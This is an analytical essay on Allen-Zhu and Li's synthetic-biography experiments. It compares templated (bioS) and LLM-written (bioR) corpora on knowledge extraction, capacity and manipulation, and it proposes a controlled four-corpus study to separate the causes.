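| Separate fine-tuning, several versions per person | 96.6% with five shuffled versions | similar improvement | no |
| Probes | more versions tie facts more closely to the name | same pattern | no |
| Capacity ratio after 1,000 exposures | about 2 | slightly lower, especially in small models | yes |

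### One biography or several

Mixed training works on both corpora, though less well on bioR. The models learn in the same odd order on both, starting with the answers to the training questions. Because questions make up 80% of the tokens, the models make only about 108 passes through the biographies in bioS and about 200 in bioR.

With separate fine-tuning, models trained on one biography per person fail on both corpora, even though Allen-Zhu and Li tried many settings. For each corpus, they tested 25 forms of LoRA, which differ in how much the add-on can change. They also fine-tuned all the parameters, using six combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small), and reported the best result. The fully fine-tuned models answered almost every question about people who appeared in the training questions but still failed on questions about other people.

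The averages of 9.7% and 10.0% are similar but probably come from different attributes. A model that always gave the most common answer would score just under 3%. On bioS, most of the accuracy above that comes from birth dates, which always follow the name. In the four bioR biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the birth date never comes first.

The right bioS figure to compare with bioR is also not obvious. Llama varies the order of the facts somewhat from person to person, so the closest match may be the version of bioS with one random order per person. Models extracted only 4.4% from that version, less than half as much as from bioR. Llama also tends to repeat part of the name where bioS would have a pronoun, as in "Nicole currently lives in Cincinnati", which may help models extract more from bioR.

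Extraction improves on both corpora when each person has several biographies. As the number of biographies per person grows, the P-probe predicts facts at earlier positions in the text, and the Q-probe predicts more of them from the name alone. The Q-probe is better for comparing the two corpora because its input contains no biography, so early clues such as "P&G" can't raise its accuracy.

### Capacity

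The capacity experiments of 2024 are better matched. For both corpora, Allen-Zhu and Li showed the models each fact 1,000 times and used the same optimizer settings. The small difference in the peak ratio is therefore good evidence that free prose doesn't greatly reduce how much a model can store. Small models lost more capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that these models have more trouble with Llama's varied sentences.

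The small models' loss could have a simpler cause. In the embedding table, the ratio counts only the tokens that occur in the corpus, and free prose must use more than the 3,275 in bioS. Suppose bioR uses 10,000, and take a model with four layers and a width of 256:

- On bioS it counts as having 3.1 million parameters in its layers and 0.8 million for its tokens, 4.0 million in all after rounding.
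- On bioR the tokens would take 2.6 million, for a total of 5.7 million.

Its capacity ratio would be 30% lower on bioR even if it stored exactly the same facts. For the smallest standard GPT-2, which has 88 million parameters on bioS, the same change would lower the ratio by only about 6%. A larger vocabulary does require extra parameters, but this doesn't show that small models have trouble understanding the prose.

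Llama's invented details lower the ratio on bioR, while clues such as "insurance agent" raise it. These effects partly cancel out, leaving a small difference between the corpora, and either effect could be larger than that difference.

A similar capacity ratio also doesn't mean that models can answer questions equally well. In the 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li checked extraction on resampled bioS but reported only the capacity ratio for bioR.

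### Adding a second group of people

Adding biographies of other people raised extraction greatly on bioR and even more on bioS. Allen-Zhu and Li call the original 100,000 people the minority and the 100,000 added people celebrities, because the web contains many different texts about famous people.

Extraction for the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8% on bioS and from 10.0% to 76.3% on bioR. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the minority instead of the celebrities made a negligible difference.

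More repetition can't explain the gain. Each celebrity has five texts and each minority person has one, so minority biographies should make up a sixth of the total. (The paper gives this fraction for the celebrities, apparently by mistake.) If the runs were the usual length, the model made about 90 passes through each minority biography in bioS, compared with 540 when it trained on them alone. Even if the paper's fraction is right, it made only about 450.

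The celebrities' varied biographies probably teach the model to connect facts with names, and it then seems to do the same for people with only one text. Results from both probes support this explanation, since the minority's attributes were more closely tied to their names after the celebrities were added.

How much the celebrities help depends partly on whether their biographies look like those of the minority:

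| Minority, one biography each | Celebrities, five biographies each | Extraction for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| bioS, random order for each person | bioS, shuffled | 4.4% to 86.8% |
| bioS, same order for everyone | bioS, shuffled | rises less |
| bioS, random order, full name in every sentence | bioS, shuffled, name only once | rises less |
| bioR | bioR | 10.0% to 76.3% |
| bioR, full names throughout | bioR, full names throughout | reaches 82.2% |

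The fixed-order case is the clearer evidence that format matters. Those people started at 9.7%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The model can still predict their employers from the preceding facts, regardless of what it has learned from the celebrities.

The case with full names is harder to interpret. Without celebrities, the model could already answer 31% to 38% of the questions about the university, major, employer and work city. It therefore had less room to improve, so a smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that the difference in format did harm.

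The large gain on bioR makes it unlikely that the model transfers what it has learned only between nearly identical sentences. The bioS results left that possibility open because the minority and the celebrities share the same few hundred sentence templates, which bioR doesn't use. But the same LLM wrote both groups' bioR biographies from similar prompts, so they may share openings, stock phrases and a usual order of facts. Real web pages about famous and obscure people differ more from each other.

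### How well the experiments match

Allen-Zhu and Li expected bioR to be harder and gave it a larger model and more training. The text differs in several ways as well:

| | bioS | bioR |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 302 million |
| Training steps | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| Passes with one biography per person | about 540 | about 1,000 |
| Order of facts | set by a program | chosen by Llama |
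| Wording | 291 templates | free prose |
| Facts from outside the table | none | job titles, families, hobbies |
| Names of values | always the same | sometimes "MIT" or "P&G" |

These differences do little to weaken a claim about failure. If models fail to extract facts from one biography per person under both sets of conditions, the stiff sentences of bioS can't be the only cause. The two runs with 682 million parameters are stronger evidence for this, because both models failed even though model size and training length were equal.

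The results from the two corpora agree, but both corpora have one short text per person and usually give the full name once, at the start. A longer free biography that repeated the same facts might lead to better extraction from a single text. Both corpora also use the same fact table, so they can't show whether the failure would occur with correlated attributes.

The gap of 8.9 points in mixed training is much harder to interpret. The model trained on bioR had more parameters and more exposures and still did worse. With equal models and training, the gap might well be wider, but these results don't show how wide. Sampling error explains almost none of it, since a test on 50,000 people has a margin of error below half a point for each attribute, but differences between training runs could matter more.

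Even with equal training, the cause would remain open. The bioR model might do worse because:

- the biography doesn't state the fact, as when Nicole Pratt "lives in" the city where she should work
- the model answers "P&G" and the test accepts only "Procter & Gamble"
- invented details take up space or attention
- the order of facts varies too little, or the wording makes them harder to learn

Mixed training and adding celebrities are quite different methods, but they gave similar results within each corpus. They reached 77.7% and 76.3% on bioR, and 86.6% and 86.8% on bioS. This suggests that something in the single biographies limits both methods. On bioR, missing or altered facts are an obvious candidate, but missing facts can't account for the whole shortfall. Replacing pronouns and partial names with full names raised the bioR figure for adding celebrities from 76.3% to 82.2% without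 adding any facts about anyone's work city.

The corpora also differ in the two-group experiment, where a program shuffled the celebrities' sentences in bioS but Llama chose their order in bioR. The smaller gain on bioR could come from less variation in the order of the celebrities' sentences, harder prose in the minority's biographies, or both.

### Failures shown on bioS alone

In their 2023 paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what models can do with facts beyond repeating them. They used both corpora for positive results, such as retrieving two facts with one question. They used only bioS for negative results because they could control the order of knowledge in it.

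This is a good reason for inverse search, where a model fails to name a person from their attributes if the training text always gives the name first. BioR biographies often repeat part of the name later. Pratt's, for example, repeats "Nicole" in its last sentence, after her birth date and college. A model trained on bioR that could name Nicole from her birth date might have learned the connection in that direction from the text. A failure on bioR would still have been informative, because the model would have failed despite this possible help.

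Models had trouble giving the work city before the employer. Testing this also requires a corpus in which the facts always appear in the same order, and bioR can't provide one without further filtering.

The argument is weaker for classification and comparison. In these tests, Allen-Zhu and Li start with a model trained on five shuffled versions of each bioS biography, which can already extract birth months and majors almost perfectly. They then train it to answer questions that require one further step. To compare majors, for instance, they gave each one an arbitrary score for "luckiness" and asked which of two people had the luckier major. The accuracies in percent are:

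| Question | People in training questions | Guessing | Answering directly | Naming the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

Here the model fails to use a fact it can already extract. The order of sentences in the biographies no longer matters much, so it doesn't rule out using bioR.

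A better reason to prefer bioS is that extraction from it is so accurate. If a model trained on bioR failed to compare two majors, it might simply not know them. But researchers can correct for this with a calculation that Allen-Zhu and Li themselves use. In the even-month test, the model named the month correctly for 91.0% of people. If it guesses for the rest, it should be right in

91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5%

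of cases, close to the 94.2% they measured.

If a model trained on bioR could name the major of 80% of people, it could name both majors in 64% of pairs. Guessing on the other pairs would bring its expected accuracy to 82%. If it scored only 54% when answering directly, poor extraction would explain some of its errors but not most. Allen-Zhu and Li could therefore have run these tests on bioR too.

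They could reply that bioS gives the model its best chance. They got the same negative results on a larger version of bioS with new wording and a new order at every exposure, and if a model fails on text that clean, messier text seems unlikely to help. I expect this is right for an arbitrary luckiness score, which no biography mentions, but I'm less sure about natural categories.

Free prose can include the category along with the fact, for example the word "scientist" as well as the person's major, so a model might learn the category directly.

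Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, which had trained on ordinary text, with about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies. It gave people's birth dates correctly 99% of the time. When it had to compare two birth dates directly, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. This suggests that the failure isn't limited to templated text, but GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect its training text.

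### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out what makes bioR harder, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could make four corpora from one fact table and train the same model on each:

| Corpus | How to make it | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | a program fills in sentences, in the same order for everyone | |
| Shuffled templates | the program puts the same sentences in random order | order |
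| Strict paraphrase | an LLM rewrites each shuffled biography, keeps its order and adds nothing | wording and style |
| Free writing | an LLM writes from the row, as in bioR | added and altered facts, and order |

The last step still changes both the order of the facts and how freely the LLM writes. To separate these effects, researchers could generate the free biographies first, record the order of the six facts in each, and then make a second set of strict paraphrases in the same orders. Any remaining difference would come from what the LLM added or altered, or from how it phrased the facts when it had more freedom.

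Each corpus should come in two forms, one with a single text per person and one with five, with the same number of exposures in both. Two texts per person may be too few. Allen-Zhu and Li report that on shuffled bioS, extraction of the employer rose from 83.3% with two texts to 95.1% with five. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) found that accuracy began to level off at around three paraphrases per fact, but it fine-tuned an existing Llama model on facts about companies. A model trained from scratch could need more paraphrases.

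Free biographies make equal exposure difficult, because one may name the employer four times and another only once. Researchers could train on the same number of biographies from each corpus and then compare people whose employer appears equally often. They could also have another model answer the six questions while reading each free biography. Scoring only the facts that this model finds would show how much of the gap comes from facts that the text doesn't state. The scoring should accept other names for the right company, such as "P&G", in a separate count, so that they don't look like missing facts.

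If models did equally well on shuffled templates and strict paraphrases but worse on free writing, the likely cause would be the added or altered facts. If they already did worse on the strict paraphrases, the likely cause would be the wording. A further corpus could test invented details alone by having a program add a few sentences about hobbies or family after the six facts in each strict paraphrase. These details would take up training tokens, but they couldn't serve as clues to the values before them.

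None of this would be very expensive. Training a model with 124 million parameters on 3.9 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or very roughly seven hours on one A100 processor. Training three models on each of the two forms of the four corpora would therefore take about a week on one processor. The two LLM-written corpora would need about a million texts, costing around $700 at the price Selvam and Ghosh paid.

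Several studies from 2025 already cover parts of this comparison. Zucchet and colleagues compared fixed and shuffled templates, which correspond to the first two rows, but they didn't test the models with questions. Zheng and colleagues used templates written by GPT-4o, so the wording came from an LLM while a program controlled the facts, but they didn't compare their corpus with freely written biographies.

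*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) comes closer to testing paraphrasing. It describes invented people, each with five attributes, using one template and two LLM paraphrases of that template. Some models trained on one document per person and others on all three. The models trained on all three answered questions much more accurately. Invented details can't explain the difference, because the LLM paraphrased the template rather than the finished biographies and so couldn't add anything about a particular person.

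However, the comparison changes both the wording and the number of versions, so it can't show whether an LLM's sentences work better or worse than a person's. It also scores only the first token of each answer. For the universities in bioS, a model could get more than a third of those tokens right without having stored where anyone studied.

For the strict paraphrases, researchers could adapt the instructions in *KItCAT* (2026), a study of how to add knowledge to language models. Its main prompt includes instructions to keep every detail, add nothing, and stay close to the original length. Nine other prompts specify different styles. The main prompt also requires a substantially different sentence structure, which could change the order of the facts. Researchers would have to replace that instruction with one to keep the order, then use a program to check that each of the six values appears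 exactly once and in the right place.
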